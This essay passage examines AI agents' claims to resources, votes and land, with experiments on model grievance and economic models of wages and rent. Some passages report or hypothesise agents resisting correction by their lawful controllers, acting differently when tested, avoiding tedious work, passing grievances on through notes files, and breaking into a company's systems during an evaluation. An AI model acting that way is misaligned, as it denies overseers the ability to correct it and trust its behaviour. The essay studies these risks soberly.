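Neither rule protects humans if agents can vote, because a majority of agents could change both. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who creates copies might have to share his vote with them. A person with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

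These rules limit the number of claimants but not the size of each claim. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One mind might benefit more than any human, or many ordinary minds might do so collectively. A quota would help in the second case but not in the first, where a single mind could have a claim to enormous resources.

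A fixed human share would handle both cases. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest. For total welfare, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as the second. They think it might also be at least 90 percent as good for humans as the first, because digital minds could make the economy vastly richer. A 0.01 percent share is only a tenth of what humans would get in the example of equal shares, but it would not shrink as agents multiplied. The deal would be ruinous if humans accepted it early, because output would have to be 10,000 times today's before 0.01 percent of it matched what humans have now.

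Shulman and Bostrom admit that such a deal would be harder to keep than to describe. One idea is to ensure that most new digital minds want to uphold it, which raises the question of whether engineered consent means anything. They cautiously favor the idea, because a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and a mild respect for human property need not interfere with the rest of its life. This is a good answer to the example of the engineered child, who had no other life to lead. It is a weaker answer to Bales, because a mind might also willingly accept much worse terms.

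### Whether agents without claims would have a common cause

Assadi thinks that denying rights to all AI systems would unite them against humans, and Salib and Goldstein think it would make attacking the other side the best move for both humans and AIs. Bryson's supporters can reply that an agent trained to want nothing for itself has no reason to side against humans, because it has no savings to defend and does not mind being deleted.

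An unselfish agent may still want land and computing power for a task such as curing a disease, and an order to shut down would stop its work. But such agents would compete with each other for the same resources, which makes an alliance among them less likely.

Barnett describes an agent that serves a billionaire perfectly until he dies. His heirs inherit it as property, but it resists them out of loyalty to him, because it concludes that he would have wanted it to continue with his plans. It could also resist the billionaire himself if he lived and his values changed. Even a selfless agent therefore has to accept correction from whoever lawfully controls it, and developers have to be able to check that it does.

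*Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) doubts that they can check this reliably in complex systems, especially once a system can tell when somebody is testing it. The paper concludes that if we keep deploying agents that can threaten or bargain, and have no credible means of controlling them, giving them "quasi-rights" is a rational way to reduce the risk of conflict. A supporter of Bryson's view could accept all of this and still refuse to deploy the agents.

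Some proposals would give agents a few legal powers without giving them economic claims of their own. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A society could create an entity that signs contracts and faces sanctions without deciding whether the entity is conscious. The AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would work this way, with humans owning the companies and therefore their profits. But the design relies on AI managers protecting a company's assets because they need those assets for their own goals. A person trying to buy land could thus face a rival bidder that has no legal claim to anything but controls a large budget.

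### Acting without knowing who counts

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has welfare. Hoel and Aguirre think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. Their view is compatible with Bales's observation that prominent theories trace consciousness to certain ways of processing information, which future systems might share. Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, expects people to demand rights and even citizenship for AI systems because they seem conscious, whether or not they are. What agents say about themselves may therefore influence voters much more than it should.

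The copying problem remains even if agents are unlikely to have welfare. Suppose there are 8 trillion agents, each with a 1 percent chance of having interests as weighty as a human's. That makes 80 billion expected claimants, ten times the number of humans, so a government that divided resources by expected claims would leave humans with 9 percent. But the agents are similar enough that probably either all of them have welfare or none do. In that case, there is a 99 percent chance that the government would be giving nine-tenths of the world's resources to machines that could not benefit from them.

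Few people would accept that gamble, and Shulman and Bostrom offer a more sensible way to hedge. They would reserve something for humans even if digital minds could probably make better use of it. The same reasoning supports reserving something for agents that probably have no welfare. Shulman and Bostrom also give special importance to preventing extremely bad lives, even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off. This might require restricting how developers train and use agents, but it would not require paying agents an income.

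Another option is to avoid creating agents that might have welfare. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that prevention, like vaccination, can be useful even if it only partly succeeds. A temporary or local ban would still reduce the number of minds that people might mistreat. Bryson would welcome avoiding such agents for other reasons. But avoiding them would be a great loss to anyone who values creating good lives, because Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries could have extremely good ones. It may also be impractical if the abilities that make agents useful also give them welfare.

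AI Frontiers argues that American states are acting too early when they ban legal status for AI and declare that it cannot be conscious, and that they should keep their options open. But if better evidence arrives, a legislature can repeal a ban much more easily than it could withdraw property and votes from trillions of agents. This is a good reason to delay broad economic rights, but not to declare that AI cannot be conscious. Such a declaration could discourage the research that would show whether the ban was a mistake.

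## Whether AI agents show anything like grievance

Researchers can test whether an AI agent complains about its treatment and whether the complaint changes what it does, though they cannot yet test whether the agent has welfare. People with a grievance over pay or taxes may strike, cheat or back a new government. Current models complain about some kinds of work, but nobody seems to have shown that models object to getting a smaller share than someone else, or that they act on their complaints.

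### Five or six rejections in a row

The most direct test comes from Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, with Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen. They published it in February 2026 through Hall's research lab, as Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and gave it a technical document to summarize according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently:

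| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with specific feedback, or five to six rounds of revision in which the manager rejected adequate summaries without saying what was wrong |
| Pay, announced after the task | Equal credits for all four workers, more credits for better performance, more credits for the winners of a coin flip, or more credits for a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
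| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

These make 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterward, each agent answered a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, labor unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI systems.

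Agents whose summaries the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system. The change was only about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or at most a third of a point. The largest change was stronger agreement with the statement "Society needs radical restructuring."

Rejected work made Sonnet 4.5 slightly but fairly reliably more critical. Sonnet had the largest standardized effect, −0.6, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. A standardized effect is the change divided by the normal spread of the answers. If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 points, that spread was only about half a point, so the effect looks large partly because Sonnet's answers vary little.

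Support for redistribution rose only in Sonnet 4.5, which started as the least progressive of the three models. Sonnet also became more critical of inequality, more favorable to unions and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not change their views on these subjects. In the tweets and opinion pieces that Hall and colleagues asked the agents to write, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished agents whose work had been rejected from the rest.

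Press coverage made the treatment sound harsher than it was. The agents had revised one summary five or six times, but Gizmodo described them grinding through boring tasks "for hours on end."

### Why the result on pay matters more

The pay conditions are the part of the experiment most relevant to a dispute over shares. Some agents learned that a coin flip had decided who got more credits, so nobody could claim to have earned the difference. Others learned that a human-operated system had received more, which resembles, on a small scale, the case of the man living on the bookkeeping agent's fees. Neither arrangement changed the agents' attitudes much, and neither did the manager's manner. Hall and colleagues found this somewhat surprising.

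The experiment was large enough to detect a strong reaction to the pay announcement. If the sessions were split evenly, about 920 agents received each version, and a comparison of two groups that size would usually detect an effect a quarter as large as Sonnet's response to rejected work.

However, Arbel and colleagues expect agents to want money because it pays for computing power, and Worker C could not spend its credits on that or anything else. The agents were also told about pay only once, after the task, whereas the rejections went on for five or six rounds. The result is therefore good evidence that these models do not react strongly to inequality itself, but weak evidence about how agents with a use for money would react.

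The agents complained about how they were treated rather than how much they received. The manager had rejected adequate work without giving a useful reason. In one session, Gemini 3 Pro advised its future self to look for "mechanisms of recourse or dialogue" in any new environment. An employer could address that complaint by explaining its decisions, without giving the agent any money or land.

The rejections also combined repetition, false criticism, the lack of an explanation and a longer conversation, each of which might matter separately. A follow-up could give agents the same amount of repetitive work with honest feedback. If the effect disappeared, arbitrary treatment would be the likely cause.

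### Notes to later instances

An agent usually forgets a session when it ends, so developers often let agents write what they have learned in a file that later instances read. Hall and colleagues ran another 320 sessions to test whether the change in attitudes could spread through such notes. They asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance working in a different setting, then gave the notes to new agents whose work the manager accepted quickly.

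The new agents still expressed more critical attitudes, on average, when their predecessors had done the rejected work. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. Hall and colleagues call this follow-up preliminary because it was small.

An agent that reads a complaint in a notes file at the start of a session may be responding to it as it would to any other text in its instructions. If so, the owner could remove the resulting attitude by deleting the complaint. But owners may not read these files, since agents write them for other agents, and thousands of copies could read the same one. A bookkeeping agent that records a complaint after a difficult week with one client could affect how other copies deal with their own clients.

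### Role-play and awareness of the test

Hall's explanation is that models have learned from human text how people talk about bad jobs. He told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that grinding work led the agents to adopt the persona of a typical Reddit user who is skeptical of American capitalism. A persona is a character that a model takes on in response to its situation, and it may disappear when the situation changes.

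Experiments with the ultimatum game support this explanation. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, and they do so more when they feel sad or disgusted. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering models toward sadness or disgust made most of them reject more unfair offers. The paper suggests that models may have learned this pattern from the many published descriptions of the game. A model could therefore copy human resentment of unfair shares without having any use for the money.

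But if agents were only repeating what people say online, unequal pay should have affected them too, because people complain about unfair pay at least as much as about pointless revisions. Perhaps announcing the unequal pay only once was too little to bring out the persona. Mentioning it in every round would test this.

Awareness of being tested is another possible explanation. Hall and colleagues found clear signs of this awareness in some of the agents' writing. An agent that recognizes an experiment on labor conditions may give the answers that seem expected of it. The result on pay is puzzling under this explanation too, since deciding wages by coin flip is an obvious prompt for complaint.

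Political questionnaires are also unreliable measures of a model's attitudes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that, in academic audits, the answers depend more on the prompt than on the model. Stated views can also drift without any mistreatment, so a small change in them is not necessarily a sign of grievance. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), small models discussed political statements with one another for eight rounds, and three of the four models moved to the right. The share of right-leaning communities rose from 75 to 96 percent for one Google model and from 30 to 37 percent for GPT-4o mini. General drift cannot explain the result from Hall and colleagues, because they compared agents whose situations differed only in the conditions they varied.

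No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Hall told Gilson he still wanted to connect the attitudes to behavior, for example by checking whether an agent summarizes the news differently after becoming more critical.

### Whether models act on what they prefer

The closest evidence on shirking comes from Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without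 knowing which outcome was attached to each text.

The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the models did not clearly try harder for what they said they preferred. The quality of their work could still rise or fall with the prompt. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons against texts written without one, while texts written when success would fund a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 percent against texts with no sponsor.

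This is a reason not to infer shirking from survey answers. But none of the rewards went to the models themselves. The experiment tested whether they work harder to bring about preferred events in the world. It did not test whether they would work harder for their own gain or less hard after unfair treatment. Zhou and Ackerman also mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

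Models avoid tedious work when they have a choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then had them perform the version they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The models usually chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, even though the amount of text required was similar. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, and the trend was strongest among models that always reason before answering.

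The 20 models included Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which Hall also tested, so the reaction to grinding work in Hall's experiment may reflect more than how models answer surveys. This aversion to tedious work also qualifies Hadfield and Koh's point that developers can design agents with no urge to shirk. Developers presumably did not intend it, since customers want agents to do such work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who co-authored the 20-model experiment, have proposed legal arrangements for agents with goals of their own, and they think such preferences could be a basis for trade.

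Still, disliking a task is different from thinking one's share is unfair. The experiment had no human comparison group, and the models could choose the shorter task without taking anything from anyone. An owner could often satisfy such a preference by giving the dull work to a simpler program.

Agents have also done serious damage for reasons unrelated to unfairness. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the testing organization METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. METR did not trace the attack to any dispute over who got what share.

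### How models divide money

In a dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another, who cannot object. People give away about 28 percent on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) put eight models in the dictator's role in *Benevolent Dictators?*, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used ten neutral wordings and collected up to 100 answers per model in each setting. Most of the models typically split the money equally, and when they didn't, they usually gave away more than half. The main exception was a small Qwen model, which kept the larger share more often than the others did.

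Superficial changes to the instructions could change the results a great deal. Gemini was far more generous when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin," though both names mean the same currency. A longer system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) also made several models more generous. The models tested were small or old by late 2026, and each one classified its own answers.

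*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also compares models with people. In the dictator game, versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. In the ultimatum game, every model except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would. A worker who accepts low offers is easy to underpay, but this willingness may not carry over from one model to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different companies and generations differ in how they cooperate.

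The models tested in these games showed no strong habit of taking more for themselves, but they were dividing money they couldn't spend, which makes it easy to be generous. The games cannot show how the models would act with something at stake. A bookkeeping agent that needed its fees to pay for computing time, for example, might divide them quite differently.

Training can also change how generous a model is, and toward whom. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models from a "prosocial" and an "antisocial" training condition in a trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. After ten fair exchanges, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to a person with no further description but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to both. The antisocial models were biased against some humans, but this bias did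 not benefit the models themselves.

An impartial agent could also leave people with little. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes a simulation in which models distribute scarce resources over a long period. Many of them favored efficiency over fairness, and social persuasion easily changed their decisions. If such a model divided electricity between a person and a productive server hall, the person might lose out for producing less, even though the model was not acting in its own interest.

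### Whether models favor other AI systems

A conflict between humans and agents would be more dangerous if agents sided with one another. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether they do, using 64 agents that played students at the same school. The researchers randomly assigned the agents to two groups, and each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the middle option gave each recipient 12 points, and other options favored one of them. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the average choice was close to an option that gave that recipient 15 points and the other 9.

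The favoritism disappeared when Wang, Gu and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice returned to almost exactly the middle, and two other sets of payoffs gave the same result. This is mildly reassuring, but the bias could return when agents doubted that the others were human. The other group contained no real people, and the school setting may have led the agents to act out human rivalries. The agents also kept none of the points, so the experiment tested loyalty to a group rather than selfishness.

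Models show a different kind of bias when they choose between texts. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between pairs of products or pairs of research papers, with one description written by a person and the other by a model. The models preferred the descriptions written by models, and the researchers warned that AI systems might discriminate against humans in general. In a later version with five models, every model picked the AI-written product description more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points.

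Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favored its own writing. Across 21,828 choices, the models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the appeal of each text and each model's general taste. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the difference could easily be zero. There was enough data to detect an advantage of 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3. The models seem to share a taste for a certain style of writing, and the data show no sign that they recognize and favor their own text.

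A preference for AI-written text could still cost people money. If customers let agents choose a bookkeeper from written offers, a bookkeeper who writes his own may lose business. He could fix this by having a model write the offer, but that would not help if the agents favored AI systems over people.

Models may also overrate the field of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 percent. But humans hold those jobs, so this bias would mostly move money between humans.

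### How people treat players they believe are AI

People are less even-handed toward AI systems than the agents in the school experiment were toward humans. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained over 12 points in groups of three, with real money at stake. Any two players could reach a deal and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but some were labeled as AI to the other players. In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about £0.73 per round, and those labeled as human earned about £0.88.

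The AI label lowered players' payoffs more than it kept them out of deals. When people labeled human faced one opponent with each label, their first offers averaged 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI." Players labeled AI earned less even when all three players agreed to the deal. The gap was nearly the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a human, although the data do not rule out a modest difference. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain for land might therefore get a worse deal than if they bargained themselves.

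The experiment used an artificial game and an online sample from the United States. It also cannot show whether people thought AI systems deserved less or merely expected them to accept less. If people expected AI systems to accept less, the games with real models suggest they were often right.

### How to tell a lasting preference from a persona

Suppose the bookkeeping agent complains that its owner keeps all its fees. To test whether it has a lasting, self-regarding preference for a larger share, researchers could first make changes that should not affect such a preference, such as rewording the question, giving the agent a cheerful character, or starting a new session without any notes. The complaint should return after these changes if it reflects a preference that came from training, but not if it reflects a persona that came from the notes or the role.

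Researchers could then test whether the agent would do unwanted work to get what it says it wants. For example, they could offer it computing time for a project of its choice in exchange for sorting thousands of receipts, a job it would otherwise avoid. If it agreed to sort more receipts as the reward grew, the reward would be worth something to it. Models' statements about what they want are a poor substitute for such a test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in games with predictions based on their answers to questions, and the most consistent mismatch concerns the model's own payoff.

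Changing who gets the reward would show whether the preference was self-regarding. An agent that worked as hard to earn computing time for a stranger's agent as for itself would care about AI systems or fairness rather than its own share. Researchers would also have to find out whether the agent counted its copies as "itself," because if it did, it might compete for land on behalf of all of them.

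Examining a model's internal activity could help answer this question but would not settle it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in two models that tracks which tasks they prefer. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, strengthening or weakening the pattern could change the model's choices. The pattern found in the helpful assistant persona also predicted the choices of an evil persona, whose preferences tended to be the opposite. Because the same pattern can underlie opposite preferences, finding it does not show that any particular preference will last.

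Finally, the test should look like ordinary work, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. No experiment described here includes all these checks.

A temporary persona can still do harm. Hall and colleagues point out that an agent may be deciding insurance claims or screening job applicants when it takes on a new attitude. An owner can end a persona by starting a new session and deleting the notes, but would have to retrain or replace an agent whose preference came from training. Salib and Goldstein think an agent with goals of its own would have reason to resist either step.

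## How unequal productivity would divide income and land

Land usually goes to whoever offers the most for it, so an AI agent that earned a hundred times what a person did could price that person out of their town without wishing them any harm. How much each could offer would depend on how productive they were, what it cost to keep them alive or running, and who owned the land to begin with.

### Humans and machines in one model

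*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines alike, as entities that absorb resources and supply work. Economists usually treat people as consumers with goals and machines as equipment that people buy. In Korinek's model, people absorb food and machines absorb electricity, and both can use anything left over to improve themselves or to multiply. The model does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

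A later talk, Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), gives total output as

*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*),

where *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the amounts of human and machine labor, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivity, and *T* is a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Humans and machines together absorb all the output:

*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y*.

This equation tracks where resources end up, not who legally owns them. If the owner of the bookkeeping agent spends everything it earns on more servers, the machines absorb all of that income, even though he owns them. If he spends it on a holiday, humans absorb it. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes that centers on a similar choice, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves.

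### When machines leave more for people

A machine supports people if it adds more to output than it absorbs, and competes with them if it adds less. In Korinek's simplest example, humans and machines can do the same work and land earns a fixed share α of output. He starts with an economy of humans who own all the land. Adding machines leaves more for these people only if

(1 − α) *A*ₘ/*s*ₘ > *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ,

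where *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ are the upkeep of a machine and a person, meaning the output that each needs to keep going.

Suppose land earns 10 percent of output, and a machine does 5 percent more work per unit of upkeep than a person does. Because the machine has to work on land that people are already using, it adds only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 units of output for each unit of upkeep, and people end up with less. If the machine did twice as much work per unit of upkeep as a person, it would add 1.8 units and leave 0.8 for people. Each further machine would add a little less, until the last one only just covered its upkeep.

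A sensible owner would switch off the machine that adds 0.945, because it loses money. The machine could keep running only if it had other income, such as rent from its own land. An unproductive agent can therefore survive at people's expense only if it owns something or takes it, while a productive agent can be useful to people even if it owns nothing.

Korinek borrows from Thomas Malthus the assumption that a population grows when it receives more than it needs to sustain itself and shrinks when it receives less. His "maximum for humans" is therefore the largest population the economy can feed, not the highest living standard it can provide. The assumption fits machines better than people. Firms will copy an agent that earns more than it costs, but people in rich countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose. A surplus from machines would probably make people richer rather than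 more numerous, at least for a few generations.

### Who collects the rent

Once machines are productive enough to leave a surplus, the division depends on who owns the fixed factor:

| Owner of the land | What humans receive | What machines receive |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Their wages and all the rent | Only their upkeep |
| Both | Their wages and part of the rent | Their wages and part of the rent |
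| Machines | Only their wages | Their wages and all the rent |

Korinek suggests two interpretations of the first row, which leave people equally well off. Humans may own the machines along with everything else, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke," free to keep their wages but earning no more than their running costs, much as Davidson expects.

Agents could move down the table lawfully, by starting with some property or by buying land over time because they were more productive or more patient than people. An agent does not grow old, so it has less reason than a person to spend its savings. An agent might also keep part of what it earns for its owner because the owner can't supervise it closely enough, much as Millidge expects. Outside the market, agents could use their superior intelligence to extract income from people, or take resources by force. Korinek's example is a computer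 virus, which uses other people's machines without paying for them.

Korinek argues that an economy could run without human customers, because machines that buy chips and electricity also create demand, and calls the opposite view a fallacy.

He concludes that if machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and human numbers will both fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

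- Agents have no property rights, so people continue to collect all the rent.
- Agents have no use for the land and other fixed factors needed to make what people consume.
- Agents cannot do without human labor for something they need.

Bryson's rule that people should own machines would meet the first condition as long as people could enforce it. The second seems unlikely for energy, which both humans and AI agents need, and uncertain for land. Salib and Goldstein hope for something like the third. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical world that meets none of the three, in which people have already lost all economic and political power. In one region after another, using land for solar panels to power machines becomes more profitable than growing crops, and most people eventually starve. Korinek would try to prevent such an outcome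 with guaranteed incomes, property reserved for humans, or efforts to steer the technology.

### Why wages could fall while output rises

Barnett makes a similar argument about wages, without the assumption that human numbers will fall. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, uses a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

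Here *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If AGI can do everything a person can, each new AI system counts as another worker.

Suppose land earns 10 percent of output, and labor and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same. Output rises about 500-fold, but wages fall by half because each worker has a thousandth as much land, so people who live only on wages become poorer. If land earns 30 percent, output rises about 126-fold and wages fall to an eighth of their original level.

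Wages could fall sooner if agents multiplied faster than the equipment they worked with. Barnett notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a monumental task. A shortage of factories and railroads could therefore lower wages well before land became the main constraint.

In an economy of humans alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and labor would become scarce again. Agents that need less upkeep than humans for the same work remove this floor. Suppose an agent does half as much work as a human worker and needs a tenth of the upkeep. Two agents can then replace the worker for a fifth of what he needs to live on, and once agents are plentiful, no employer will pay him more than that. He would still have a comparative advantage in some job, but that job might not pay enough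 for food.

Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. These are his personal judgments, not results of the formula. In making them, he also allowed for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI systems with important decisions.

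### The case for rising wages

The main counterargument is that technology may improve fast enough to offset the growing scarcity of land. In the example with a land share of 10 percent, wages would stay level if the technology term *A* doubled while labor and capital grew a thousandfold. AI systems doing research might increase *A* far more than that. Wages have risen since the Industrial Revolution because innovation outpaced population growth. Barnett accepts that AI could have the same effect, perhaps for many years after AGI is in wide use.

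Barnett replies that innovation must eventually run out. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think wages cannot rise forever, but it hardly supports a date as early as 2125. Even at 30 percent a year, growth on that scale would take about 1,100 years. Innovation could run out much earlier, but Barnett believes we are still far from the physical limits. His forecast for this century therefore depends mostly on agents multiplying too fast for other things to keep up.

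Wages might also hold up if some work remained for humans. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks of differing complexity and let machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation makes labor less scarce, while investment in capital makes it scarcer again, so wages depend on which is faster. Their simulations give very different results:

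| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise indefinitely, while output grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
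| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |
| Business as usual, with a fixed factor that earns 10 percent of output | A steady fraction each year, but never all of them | Peak after about 10 years |

The last row differs from the first only because output now requires an input in fixed supply. Capital therefore accumulates more slowly, and automation eventually outpaces its growth. After about 25 years labor is no longer scarce, even though some tasks still require a human.

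But that simulation holds the general level of technology constant. When Korinek and Suh separately let AI speed up research, the returns to every factor rise, including wages. We cannot tell from their results which effect would be stronger, because they do not model the two together. A "collapse" in their model means that labor becomes no more valuable than the capital that can replace it, and a wage at that level could still cover the cost of living.

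They suggest that people might choose to keep some jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs," wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. The man might then earn a living as a bookkeeper for people who liked having a human one and could pay for it.

Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. Barnett expects that many could live on investments, state support or charity, and is therefore broadly optimistic about human welfare. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, likewise argue that taxes could, under plausible conditions, compensate the losers without distorting the economy.

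### Goods and land: an illustration

Growth would make it easier to support people without wages, but not in every respect. As an illustration, suppose that the humans in an economy together need 40 units of goods a year and 40 of its 100 equal plots of land for housing. Total land rent stays at 10 percent of output, which grows from 100 units to 1,000 as agents take over the work.

| | Output 100, land earns 10% | Output 1,000, land earns 10% | Output 1,000, land earns 30% |
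|---|---|---|---|
| Goods for humans | 40 (40% of output) | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| Rent per plot | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rent on 40 plots | 4 (4%) | 40 (4%) | 120 (12%) |
| Total cost | 44 (44%) | 80 (8%) | 160 (16%) |

As output grows tenfold, the cost of the goods falls from 40 percent of output to 4 percent. The cost of the housing land stays at 4 percent because rents grow as fast as output. If land's share of output also rises to 30 percent, the cost of the housing land rises to 12 percent.

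The total falls as a share of output, so the economy can afford it more easily, but anyone with a fixed income is worse off. Before growth, an income of 44 units pays for everything. After growth, it buys the same goods but leaves enough to rent only 4 of the 40 plots, so a pension indexed to food prices would fall behind rent.

Land's share of income could rise or fall. Korinek's simplest example and Barnett's formula both assume it stays constant. It would rise if agents wanted more and more land and had no good substitute for it. It would fall if they could stack servers in towers or put them in deserts or in space. Agents and people may also often need different plots, since server halls need power lines and people need to live near one another. Even so, Korinek expects the cost of living to fall more slowly for people than for machines, because what people buy takes more human labor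 to produce.

Higher rents also raise landowners' income. If rent makes up 10 percent of an output of 1,000, people without wages need to own 80 of the 100 plots to pay their whole bill from rent. If it makes up 30 percent, they need only 54. So people who own enough land gain when agents bid up its price, but the man in our example would lose because he owns none.

### Who owns the agents

Korinek notes that the machines in his model could also stand for rich people who use technology to enhance their own minds and bodies. The same unequal division of income and land would then arise among humans. It could also arise without enhancement, because people who own many good agents can outbid people who own few or none.

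*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Advantages in quality and number multiply. If one person can afford a single agent that finds one client a week, and a large firm runs 100 that each find two, the firm gains 200 clients for every one that person gains. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell basic agents cheaply to nearly everyone and charge more for better planning, more tools and large numbers of copies. Two people with identical agents may also get different results because one is better at giving instructions.

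There are also reasons to expect less inequality. Agents are getting cheaper to run, and for many jobs a better agent adds little once a cheap one is good enough. A small business could use agents to do work that used to require a large staff. Some studies found that earlier AI tools helped inexperienced workers most. But those workers were using AI to do their own jobs better, and Sharp and colleagues are unsure whether the benefit would last once agents could do whole jobs. Their paper is more a way to sort these possibilities than evidence about which will happen, and they call for measurements that do not yet exist.

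Small early differences can grow large if people reinvest. Suppose two people start with the same savings, and one person's agents earn 10 percent a year while the other's earn 6 percent. After 10 years the first has about 1.4 times as much as the second, and after 30 years about three times as much. If both want the same plot of land, the first will outbid the second, although both are much richer than before.

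People who expected this might start competing long before AI could do their jobs. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labor at some unknown date. When it does, each household receives a share of the AI labor in proportion to its wealth raised to the power λ. With two households, one three times as rich as the other, each gets half the AI labor if λ is 0. The richer one gets 75 percent if λ is 1, 90 percent if λ is 2, and nearly 99 percent if λ is 4.

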